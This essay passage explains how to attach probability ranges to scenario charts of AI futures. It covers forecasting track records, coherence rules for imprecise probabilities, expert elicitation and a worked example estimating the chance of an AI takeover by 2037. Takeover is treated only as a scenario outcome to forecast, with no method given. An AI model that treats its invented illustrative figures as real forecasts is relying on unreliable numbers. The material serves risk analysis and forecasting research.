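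On borders, specialists did no better than generalists. Both groups beat the simple rules, but by 25 years their lead over the actual rate was small. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the requirements for building a bomb are better understood than the causes of secession. If so, forecasters might be better at predicting which countries can build human-level AI than which of them will fight over it. But this may not carry over to AI, because physicists in 1997 already knew how to make a bomb and nobody in 2022 knew how to make human-level AI.

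Slow-moving questions make all of these scores look good. Anyone could have scored 0.02 on nuclear status at five years by writing 0% for every country, and 65% of all the judgements in the study were zeros. The list of nuclear candidates included Sweden and Brazil, which attentive newspaper readers could have ruled out. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their status, and Pakistan's tests followed India's in 1998, so the specialists' advantage rests on very few separate events. The specialists kept that advantage when Tetlock and colleagues counted only the actual cases of proliferation as hard questions. But Tetlock and colleagues describe their own test as "posing easy questions in a placid period of history", whereas a chart about the arrival of human-level AI is about fast change in a period that may not be placid.

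One rare event could also have reversed the ranking. In 1997, nuclear specialists estimated a 5% chance that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within ten years, and generalists estimated 13%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better. If one had happened by 2007, the specialists' average score on the 10- and 25-year questions would have been 0.85, against 0.73 for the generalists.

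The absence of an attack also doesn't prove that the risk was low. If the risk had been 5% a year, the chance of getting through 25 years without an attack would have been 0.95²⁵, or 28%. Forecasts of a war over AI have the same problem, because a forecaster who dismisses the danger will probably have an excellent record until a war starts.

### AI results that came early

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament between June and October 2022 in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about threats to humanity. By mid-2025, the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to advances that AI later made.

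| Result | Subject experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If you treat these as four yes-or-no forecasts, the experts' probabilities give an average Brier score of about 0.58 and the superforecasters' about 0.82. Saying 50% each time would have scored 0.25.

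If the four results had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 500 by the experts' numbers. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so the forecasters probably made one large mistake rather than four separate ones.

Superforecasters and experts underestimated progress in AI but were too optimistic about the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. The median superforecaster expected it to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Superforecasters' general skill evidently didn't keep them from doing badly on AI, where people who knew the subject made smaller errors.

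Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but there was no evidence that the median beat trend extrapolation. Anyone estimating the trigger event on an AI chart should therefore look at the trend before asking a panel, and should be wary of using superforecasters alone for the upper bound.

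Later results for one-year forecasts are more encouraging. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, collected forecasts of AI progress in 2025 and compared them with the results. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much AI would matter to the public. The forecasters and questions were different from the earlier ones, so the shorter period may not be the only reason for the improvement.

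The next set of tournament questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Such an affirmation resembles the trigger event in *Trajectories to 2036* much more than a benchmark score does.

### From months to decades

A good short-range record doesn't necessarily show whose long-range forecasts to believe. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the first 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100, so a chart-maker couldn't settle a dispute about AI catastrophe by siding with the better scorers. In the study by Tetlock and colleagues, nuclear specialists and generalists disagreed about the next ten years but gave almost the same chance of nuclear use within a century, 40% and 42%, so knowing which group had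 the better record didn't help in choosing a long-range estimate.

Tetlock and colleagues also extended their accuracy curves beyond 25 years. Both groups' forecasts about borders become no better than saying 50% soon after 50 years, while the nuclear specialists' forecasts remain better than that even at a century. But each curve is based on only three periods and on the assumption that the world keeps changing at the same pace, whereas most AI charts are about an abrupt change.

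Newer records don't yet provide much evidence about long-range accuracy. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's running comparison of forecasts by AI systems and people, uses many questions, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that most of those scored so far had the shortest deadlines. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in emphasizing the benchmark's limits, though questions with later deadlines inevitably take longer to score.

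Forecasters can also fail to raise a probability enough when the period is longer, an arithmetical error that rarely arises over 76 days. If an event has a constant 10% chance in every five-year period, it has a 1 − 0.9² = 19% chance over ten years and a 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% chance over 25. Most people in Tetlock's study who started at 10% or more raised their estimates for longer periods by less than a constant risk would imply. They may have expected the risk to fall, but chart-makers who move an end date from 2030 to 2037 should check that they have adjusted the probabilities enough.

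The records of short-range forecasts therefore give the most support to probabilities for familiar kinds of events within a few years, such as a border clash or a treaty. They give some support to probabilities for similar events a decade or more away, and very little to probabilities for an AI takeover.

### A branch with no number to move

Forecasters can also revise a probability as news arrives. *Trajectories to 2036* includes a path on which the United States and China cooperate through an "AI condominium", and events between the two countries have since given readers several reasons to reconsider it.

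In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) notes that China had never said this before. In September 2026, the White House announced a channel for handling serious incidents and a regular dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", its name for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that it wasn't clear which incidents would count.

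After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

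However, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump as saying in September that the United States was at least a year ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up". He was ruling out one of the chart's routes to the condominium, in which the United States offers to share the technology from a position of strength.

Suppose the chart had given the condominium a range of 5% to 15%. A reader could then update that range by estimating how much more likely this mix of news would be if the world were heading for joint control of AI than if it weren't. If the news would be twice as likely, the odds double. For example, 10% means odds of 1 to 9, which become 2 to 9, or about 18%. The table applies the same rule to both ends of the range, with invented ratios.

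| How the reader takes the news | Ratio | New range |
|---|---|---|
| A real step toward joint control | 2 | 10% to 26% |
| Slightly encouraging | 1.2 | 6% to 17% |
| Slightly discouraging | 0.8 | 4% to 12% |

A ratio near 1 seems most reasonable, because rivals who expect to stay rivals also want a way to defuse accidents, as Washington and Moscow did when they set up their hotline during the Cold War. Other readers may prefer a higher ratio, but with numbers they can see how much they disagree. The published chart has no number for this branch, so readers can only agree that the talks are relevant to it.

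Nobody can score the branch either. If the two countries share control of AI by 2037, the chart-maker can point out that the chart included that outcome, and if they don't, that it was only one possibility among several. A forecast of 10% would score 0.81 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. The chart-maker would also have to define the branch precisely, since someone might call a hotline and an occasional meeting cooperation, even though they fall far short of the Baruch Plan. And if the range is conditional on human-level AI, and that hasn't arrived when the chart ends, only the forecast of its arrival can be scored.

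## How to attach rough probability ranges to a chart

Adding ranges to a scenario chart takes seven steps:

1. Fix the chart's date and define its end states.
2. Remove overlaps between branches.
3. Add a residual branch at every node.
4. Ask for a range for each branch, starting with the residual.
5. Check that the ranges are coherent, meaning that they can all hold together under the rules of probability.
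6. Carry the ranges along the paths to the end states.
7. Report the ranges with their definitions, and revise them as news arrives.

Several of these steps are standard practice in other fields, but nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence on a chart of AI futures. The example below applies the steps to a much simplified version of the *Trajectories to 2036* chart. Its numbers are illustrative, not forecasts.

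### Dates, definitions and overlaps

The first node of the example sorts futures by where the United States and China stand on 31 December 2036, or just before an AI takeover if that comes first. It has five branches: one state leading, parity, major war, cooperation and anything else. Each branch then splits on whether an AI takeover has happened by the end of 2037. A takeover means that AI systems control at least one of the two countries and no human authority can remove them.

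The five labels overlap, since two countries could fight a war and still end up at parity. One fix is to ask a few questions in a fixed order and stop at the first answer that determines the label.

1. Have the United States and China fought a war that killed at least 100,000 people? If so, the branch is "major war".
2. Does nobody have human-level AI, or does a third country have it? If either is true, the branch is "anything else".
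3. Do the United States and China control it jointly under an agreement? If so, the branch is "cooperation".
4. Does only one of them have it? If so, the branch is "one state leads", and if not, it is "parity".

The chart-maker chooses the order of the questions. Under this order, a treaty signed after a war counts as "major war", so a chart-maker who cares most about the postwar settlement should ask the third question first.

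Time frames can overlap too. *Definitions for Conditions*, an unsigned document for an AI scenario study, offers three for the arrival of very capable AI. The first covers arrival before 2040 and the second covers 2035 to 2070, so two people who both expected it in 2037 could easily choose different time frames. The third is labelled "greater than 50 years", but its definition also says "before 2040", presumably because someone copied the text and forgot to change it.

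The first node has "anything else" as its residual branch. The second node doesn't need an extra branch, because "no takeover" already covers every other outcome.

### Asking for the ranges

In *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios*, Rebonato, Melin and Zhang argue that scenarios without probabilities are of limited help to anyone weighing risks, and they use a large dataset to estimate those probabilities. No comparable dataset exists for AI and world politics, so the ranges on a chart of that subject have to come mostly from people's judgement.

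One well-documented way to collect judgements is the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, by Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, describes and analyses it. A group of about ten people first answer the questions separately. They then see one another's answers and discuss them with a facilitator, who encourages them to explain their disagreements. Finally, each person gives a second, anonymous answer, and the organisers combine these second answers mathematically.

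The older Delphi method also has several rounds, but its participants never talk directly, so misunderstandings are harder to clear up. Their answers may converge without becoming more accurate. IDEA's discussion lets people notice that they have read a question differently, and it doesn't aim for agreement. Such a discussion could have helped with the LEAP panel's "slow" scenario, which some people read as describing 2025 and others as describing nearly AGI.

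In the IDEA protocol, forecasters give a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate for the probability of an event. They give the bounds first so that they don't settle on one number and then add a little on each side. Hanea and colleagues used this format in the same intelligence tournament as the Good Judgment Project. Over four years, 150 people answered at least one of 155 questions, but most of the questions resolved within 12 months, so the results provide little evidence about forecasts for 2036.

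Hanea and colleagues concede that the bounds may lack a clear meaning when an event can happen only once. They value the bounds mainly because people think harder about a best estimate after giving them. Walley (1996), in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, interprets such bounds as betting prices. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if there is a major war. Someone who gives war a range of 5% to 15% would buy a ticket at any price below 5 cents and sell one at any price above 15 cents. Between those prices, the range doesn't determine what the person should do.

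On this view, a range doesn't have to contain a true probability, and a person can sensibly give a range without having a best estimate. A best estimate is still worth asking for, because a Brier score requires a single number. For an AI takeover, the bet is only a thought experiment, since nobody expects to collect on it.

People should give the range for "anything else" before they consider the other branches in detail. This might keep them from giving it too little probability, as the students did in the car experiment. The precaution takes little effort, but it is untested.

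Suppose one person gives the following answers. The ranges in the right-hand column are conditional on the branch.

| Branch | Range for the branch | Range for an AI takeover within it |
|---|---|---|
| One state leads | 15–35% | 10–40% |
| Parity | 15–35% | 20–60% |
| Major war | 5–15% | 10–50% |
| Cooperation | 5–15% | 5–25% |
| Anything else | 10–70% | 0–10% |

### Sizing the residual branch

"Anything else" includes some futures that are easy to name, such as one in which nobody has human-level AI by the end of 2036. On the LEAP panel's figures, that future alone has a probability of more than 80%, which is above the table's 70% for "anything else" as a whole. Someone who accepted those figures would have to raise the residual and lower the probability of every named branch. A better chart for that person would begin with a separate node for whether human-level AI arrives in time, so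 that doubts about timing don't dominate the other estimates.

The residual also includes futures that nobody has thought of, whose probability is much harder to estimate. Analysts of nuclear waste repositories face a similar problem. According to *Scenario Analysis for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Waste Repositories* (Tosoni, Salo and Zio, 2018), they haven't agreed on what makes a set of scenarios comprehensive.

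One rough approach is to collect old scenario charts on similar subjects and count how many left out the real outcome. If three out of ten did, 30% is a starting point for the chance that a new chart will too. But ten charts is a small sample, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 60%. The old charts may also have covered calmer periods.

The named branches provide a check on the residual. Their upper bounds add up to 35 + 35 + 15 + 15 = 100% and their lower bounds add up to 40%, which leaves 0% to 60% for the residual. The direct answer was 10% to 70%, so the two ranges overlap a good deal, but the direct answer's upper bound is 10 percentage points higher.

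### Rules for ranges

Ranges don't have to add up to 100%, but they must leave room for a set of probabilities that does. Three rules ensure this:

- The lower bounds add up to at most 100%.
- The upper bounds add up to at least 100%.
- No upper bound exceeds 100% minus the sum of the other lower bounds.

In symbols, if branch i has lower bound lᵢ and upper bound uᵢ, then

Σ lᵢ ≤ 1 ≤ Σ uᵢ, and uᵢ ≤ 1 − (sum of the other l's).

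The counterpart to the third rule is that no lower bound may be less than 100% minus the sum of the other upper bounds. Walley gives equivalent conditions for any exhaustive set of mutually exclusive possibilities. *Information Fusion on Belief Networks* (2020) lists the rules together and cites both Walley and de Campos, Huete and Moral (1994).

The betting interpretation shows why the first two rules matter. Someone who gives three branches lower bounds of 40%, 40% and 30% should be willing to pay almost $1.10 for a set of three tickets, one on each branch. Exactly one ticket will pay out $1, so they would lose about 10 cents whatever happened. With upper bounds of 30% on all three branches, they would sell the set for slightly over 90 cents and then owe $1.

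*Credal Valuation Networks for Machine Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2022) gives a short proof of the third rule. If a branch can reach its upper bound, some set of probabilities gives it exactly that value. In that set, every other branch has at least its lower bound, and the probabilities add up to 100%. The upper bound plus the other branches' lower bounds therefore can't exceed 100%.

In the example, the lower bounds add up to 50% and the upper bounds to 170%, so the first two rules hold. The third rule fails for "anything else":

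100 − (15 + 15 + 5 + 5) = 60%.

The residual can't be 70% likely if the other four branches take up at least 40%. *Unifying Practical Uncertainty Representations* (2008) calls ranges with such bounds "non-reachable" and replaces each faulty bound with the most extreme probability that still fits the other ranges. This lowers the residual's upper bound from 70% to 60%. The other upper bounds are already well below their limits. For "one state leads", the upper bound is 35% and the limit is 100 − (15 + 5 + 5 + 10) = 65%.

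Breaking one of the first two rules is more serious, because then no set of probabilities fits the ranges and someone has to change an answer. Breaking the third can be fixed mechanically, but the result may not match what the person believes. Someone who thinks the residual could be 70% should lower the minimums for the named branches, perhaps from 15% to 10% for both "one state leads" and "parity". A chart-maker should ask which answer the person wants to change before cutting the 70%.

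### From branches to an overall range

The range for a single path runs from the product of its low estimates to the product of its high estimates. The chance of parity followed by a takeover is between 0.15 × 0.20 = 3% and 0.35 × 0.60 = 21%. Ranges widen quickly in relative terms as paths get longer. A path with five steps of 50% to 80% each has a probability of about 3% to 33%.

The chance of a takeover by any route takes more care. Adding up the highest value for each path gives

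14 + 21 + 7.5 + 3.75 + 6 = 52.25%,

which is too high. It gives the five branches their upper bounds all at once, and those add up to 160%.

The correct method shifts probability among the branches while keeping the total at 100%. It starts with every branch at its lower bound, which adds up to 50% and leaves 50 points to distribute. The highest overall chance of a takeover comes from giving those points first to the branches where a takeover could be most likely. Parity is first because the chance of a takeover in that branch could be as high as 60%. It gets 20 points, which bring it to its upper limit of 35%. War gets the next 10 points, and "one state leads" gets the last 20.

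The lowest chance of a takeover comes from using its lower bounds and giving all 50 spare points to the safest branch, "anything else", which has room for them.

| Branch | Lowest overall chance | Highest overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| One state leads | 15% × 10% = 1.50% | 35% × 40% = 14.00% |
| Parity | 15% × 20% = 3.00% | 35% × 60% = 21.00% |
| Major war | 5% × 10% = 0.50% | 15% × 50% = 7.50% |
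| Cooperation | 5% × 5% = 0.25% | 5% × 25% = 1.25% |
| Anything else | 60% × 0% = 0.00% | 10% × 10% = 1.00% |
| **Total** | **5.25%** | **44.75%** |

The overall range is therefore about 5% to 45%. If the person had kept the 70% and lowered the two minimums to 10% instead, the bottom of the range would have been only slightly lower, at 3.75%, and the top would have been the same.

Walley's general method is to sort the branches by how likely the outcome is within each, then give each branch in turn as much probability as the ranges allow. Sangalli, Krak and De Campos (2025) use the same argument in a proof in *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions*. For a longer tree, a chart-maker can work backward from the last nodes, using the range calculated at each node as the conditional range for the branch that leads to it.

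Sangalli and colleagues found that a faster, shortcut method often produced ranges too wide to be practical. In one of their examples, a version of it produced a range that was too narrow. Four branches each have a probability of 20% to 30%, and the outcome's lowest chances within them are 20%, 40%, 80% and 90%. The lowest overall chance is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 52%, but the shortcut gives 54%. On a chart with a few branches at each node, the exact method takes only minutes in a spreadsheet.

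### Which range matters most

One way to find which of the example's ten ranges deserve more research is to replace each in turn with its midpoint and recalculate the overall range.

| Range replaced by its midpoint | Overall chance of a takeover | Width in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.25–44.75% | 39.5 |
| Probability of "anything else" (35%) | 7.25–36.75% | 29.5 |
| Takeover, given parity (40%) | 8.25–37.75% | 29.5 |
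| Takeover, given one state leads (25%) | 7.5–39.5% | 32 |
| Probability of parity (25%) | 7.25–41.25% | 34 |
| Takeover, given war (30%) | 6.25–41.75% | 35.5 |
| Takeover, given "anything else" (5%) | 8.25–44.25% | 36 |
| Probability of one state leading (25%) | 6.25–43.25% | 37 |
| Probability of war (10%) | 5.75–43.5% | 37.75 |
| Probability of cooperation (10%) | 5.5–44% | 38.5 |
| Takeover, given cooperation (15%) | 5.75–44.25% | 38.5 |

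Settling either the size of the residual or the danger under parity narrows the range by a quarter, more than settling any other quantity. The original chart leaves out the first of these because it has no residual branch.

The result of the test depends on the true value of the residual. If research showed that the residual was 60%, the overall range would shrink to 19.5 points, but if it was 10%, the range would still be 34 points wide.

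Replacing several ranges with single values at once is also useful. If the person knew all five branch probabilities (say 25%, 25%, 10%, 10% and 30%) but nothing more about takeovers, the overall range would be 9% to 35.5%. If they instead knew the chances of a takeover were at the midpoints of their ranges, the overall range would be 15% to 28.5%. With these numbers, learning more about how AI systems behave would narrow the answer more than learning how the United States and China will get along. Other numbers could reverse this, so a chart-maker should run the test on real answers before deciding what to study.

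### Several people's ranges

The simplest way to combine ranges from several people is to average their lower bounds and average their upper bounds. If each person's ranges obey the three rules, the averages do too, because the rules involve only sums. Medians may break the rules, for the same reason that the medians in the surveys didn't add up to 100%.

Averages can hide a disagreement, though. If one person gives war 2% to 8% and another gives it 20% to 40%, the average range is 11% to 24%, which doesn't overlap the first person's range at all. The alternative is an envelope, which runs from the lowest lower bound to the highest upper bound, here 2% to 40%. Envelopes also obey the rules if everyone's ranges do. They suit small groups better than large ones, because one extreme answer can stretch them almost from 0% to 100%. A chart could print the average with the envelope in small type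 next to it.

Keeping only the overlap of everyone's ranges is riskier. In this example there is no overlap, and even when there is one, the result can break the rules.

An organiser may want to give some people's estimates more weight. Hanea and colleagues note that equal weights often do quite well compared with more sophisticated schemes, and advise against weights based on self-ratings, peer ratings or citations. The best-known alternative, Cooke's Classical Model, asks experts extra questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn, and gives more weight to those who do well. Researchers still argue about whether differences in skill are stable enough for this to work. For an AI chart, the extra questions could cover next year's AI results and trade disputes, but in the 2022 tournament people's short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of risks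 by 2100.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) suggests another way to score forecasts on questions that nobody can check soon. Forecasters earn points for correctly predicting what other forecasters will say. This rewards them for understanding other views, but nobody loses points for a mistake the whole group shares.

### Words instead of numbers

Some chart-makers will prefer words to numbers, and intelligence agencies have tied words to numerical ranges. The table compares the scale in *Analytic Standards* (2015), from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, with the one in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

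| US term | US range | UK term | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

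The UK scale has gaps, so an analyst who thinks an event is 22% likely has to round up or down to the nearest range. The UK government prefers words because a figure like 55% looks too precise for judgements that mostly don't rest on quantitative data. US agencies have tried numbers. In January 1976, according to the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency began an "experiment" with percentages in two of its major product lines.

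A chart-maker can check probability words against the same three rules. Two branches at one node can't both be "likely" on the US scale, because their lower bounds add up to 110%. Four branches at one node can't all be "very unlikely", because their upper bounds add up to only 80%. These mistakes are easy to miss without the table of ranges.

The main problem is that people don't read the words as the scales intend. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, tested 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets, who didn't fully follow the official meanings. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper found that people keep their own meanings even when an official scale gives different ones. Analysts also read terms meant for chances below 10% as much higher, which is a serious problem for a chart whose worst end states may be in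 that range. And analysts guess when they have to combine several verbal probabilities, which anyone following a path through a chart has to do.

Dhami and colleagues also tested whether pictures conveyed probability better than words. Their participants looked at a diagram of 12 people linked to a central point, and judged how likely each was to belong to an insurgent group. The links showed probability with words in one version, thickness in another, and darkness in a third. Participants distinguished the intended probabilities better with words than with thickness, and about equally well with words and darkness. Different people gave quite different answers in all three versions. This experiment gives little reason to expect that readers of a scenario chart would understand thicker arrows for likelier branches without numbers.

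A writer in The Cipher Brief complains that analysts have to make overly fine distinctions to use the US scale, and would prefer broader categories. The writer worked on thousands of assessments and says only a tiny percentage used the scale. But most of its ranges are already 15 to 25 percentage points wide, so precision may not be the main reason analysts avoid it.

### Rankings

A chart-maker who won't give numbers at all can still put the branches in order. A ranking of five branches, with no other information, implies these ranges:

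| Place in the ranking | Implied range |
|---|---|
| First | 20–100% |
| Second | 0–50% |
| Third | 0–33% |
| Fourth | 0–25% |
| Fifth | 0–20% |

These are too wide for most purposes, so a ranking is more useful when added to ranges. If the person in the example also judges that "anything else" is at least as likely as any named branch, then "anything else" can no longer be 10% while parity is 35%, and the highest overall chance of a takeover falls from about 45% to 38%.

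Walley argues that people should be free to mix comparisons, words and numbers in this way, and should stop when they have nothing more to add. In his example of a football match, three verbal judgements put the chance of a win between a third and a half. A popular method for turning such judgements into single numbers assigns one third each to a win, a draw and a loss, just as it would for someone who knows nothing about the match.

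### Cross-impact analysis

A chart built from a long table of factors needs a different approach, because the factors influence one another. In cross-impact analysis, which two of Herman Kahn's colleagues at RAND devised, analysts estimate how each outcome would change the chances of the others. The Battelle method that Millett used is a version of cross-impact analysis.

The number of comparisons grows quickly as factors are added. Battelle's maximum of 24 factors, with three states each, gives 72 states, and experts have to compare each one with the 69 states of the other factors. That makes 72 × 69 = 4,968 cells, though experts could leave many blank. There are 3²⁴, or about 282 billion, possible scenarios. In each run, the software uses the experts' answers to move every starting probability to 1 or 0, which produces one complete scenario.

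How often each scenario comes up depends on the experts' inputs, and the results don't include ranges showing how unsure the experts were. Roponen and Salo point out in *A probabilistic cross‐impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis* that many other versions of cross-impact analysis don't attach probabilities to scenarios at all. In *Using cross‐impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment*, Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2022) consider this a problem in safety work, where an estimate may overstate the risk but should never understate it. They favour a probabilistic version that calculates lower and upper bounds.

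Cross-impact analysis isn't worth the effort for a chart with five branches, because the conditional ranges already let the danger of a takeover differ from branch to branch. It makes more sense for a set like the Centre for Future Generations' nine factors, where judging every combination separately would take hundreds of estimates.

### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute tried building a tree out of forecasting questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, then named earlier events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change their estimate a lot. The institute's staff turned these events into 75 questions with detailed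 rules for deciding the answers.

One question is whether, by 2030, AI systems will have done something drastic to a country's people, such as preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Most scenario charts lack this kind of definition.

Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance of each event, and the chance of extinction if it did or didn't happen. From these answers, the researchers calculated how much they should expect the answer to each question to change a forecaster's estimate of extinction risk. A question scores low if its event would change the estimate little, even if the event is likely, or if the event is almost certain not to happen, even if it would change the estimate a lot. Questions from the interviews that would resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites.

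Even so, answering the best question would, on average, resolve only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction. Whatever questions people ask, the range in a long-range forecast will probably keep most of its width for decades.

The method also lets forecasters check that their estimates are consistent. Suppose a forecaster gives a warning event a 20% chance, and puts the risk of extinction at 15% if it happens and 4% if it doesn't. The overall risk must be 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 4% = 6.2%. If the forecaster's initial estimate of the overall risk was 10%, at least one of the four numbers has to change.

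McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the method is laborious and suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future. Their samples were small, and the forecasters sometimes spent no more than a minute on a question. The public can now use Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) to forecast four of the most informative events, and the chance of extinction if each one does or doesn't happen. A chart-maker could borrow the idea with little effort by adding two or three such events to each branch, as signs that the future is heading that way.

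### Reporting and revising

The published chart should show each range next to its branch, with the date, the definitions, and a note on who gave the answers. Conditional ranges need the condition spelled out, for example "20–60% if both countries have human-level AI". Otherwise many readers will probably take 20–60% as the overall chance of a takeover.

Little of the research above tests how ordinary readers understand numerical ranges, so a chart-maker has to guess and then check. Readers may see "5–45%" and remember 25%, although the method gives no reason to think the middle is more likely than the ends. Counts may be clearer than percentages, since counting people out of 100 greatly reduced errors in Tversky and Kahneman's health survey question. The chart could say "in somewhere between 5 and 45 of every 100 futures like these". Asking ten people to explain a draft would reveal the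 worst misunderstandings.

A range also doesn't show how good the evidence behind it is. The UK government adds a separate rating of high, moderate or low confidence, based on the information available, how rigorously analysts have examined it and how fast the situation is changing. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. On a chart, a short note under each range, such as "based on past wars, none of them over AI", would show how good the evidence is.

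ODNI also expects analysts to name the signs that would change a judgement and to explain any change from an earlier report. Revising one branch means revisiting the others, because the probabilities must sum to 100%. If news doubles the odds of cooperation, its range rises from 5–15% to about 10–26%. The lower bound for parity then falls from 15% to about 13% if cooperation started at its upper bound of 15% (0.15 / 1.15 = 0.13).

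### Whether so wide a range is any use

A range of 5% to 45% excludes both the view that the risk is negligible and the view of those who, like Soares, put ruin above 90%. A sceptic could still object that so wide a range amounts to saying that nobody knows. In a real chart, the case for excluding those views would be only as convincing as the ten ranges used to calculate the overall one.

In reply to a similar complaint, Walley says that the imprecision comes from the judgements, so a method that gave a narrower answer would have to add assumptions that nobody made. One of his examples is easy to adapt to the 2036 chart. Suppose that whenever China steals the technology, the two countries reach parity, and that at least 99.9% of futures with parity are peaceful. The chance of peace after a theft could still be anything from 0% to 100%, because futures with theft might be only 0.1% of those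 with parity, and they might be exactly the ones with a war.

One more judgement can make this range useful. If at least 1% of the futures with parity began with a theft, then at most a tenth of the futures with theft can end in war, so the chance of peace after a theft is at least 90%. A useless range can mean that an important question is missing, and that question may be easy to ask.

Some decisions don't need a narrow probability range. Suppose an AI takeover would do 100 units of harm, and any one of three programmes would be certain to prevent it.

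| Cost of the programme | Worth buying if the chance of a takeover is above | Decision with a range of 5–45% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 4% | Buy |
| 20 units | 20% | The range doesn't settle it |
| 50 units | 50% | Don't buy |

In the middle row, Walley would consider either decision reasonable. Based on the earlier test, an official who needs a firmer answer would first investigate the size of the residual and the danger under parity.

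Comparing two policies can be easier than judging one, even when their ranges overlap. If a policy halved the chance of a takeover in every branch without changing the chances of the branches themselves, the overall range would fall from 5–45% to about 3–22%. The policy would halve the risk wherever it lay in the original range, so it would be the better choice if it had no downsides. A reader who saw only the two ranges might wrongly conclude that the policy could raise the risk, say from 10% to 20%.
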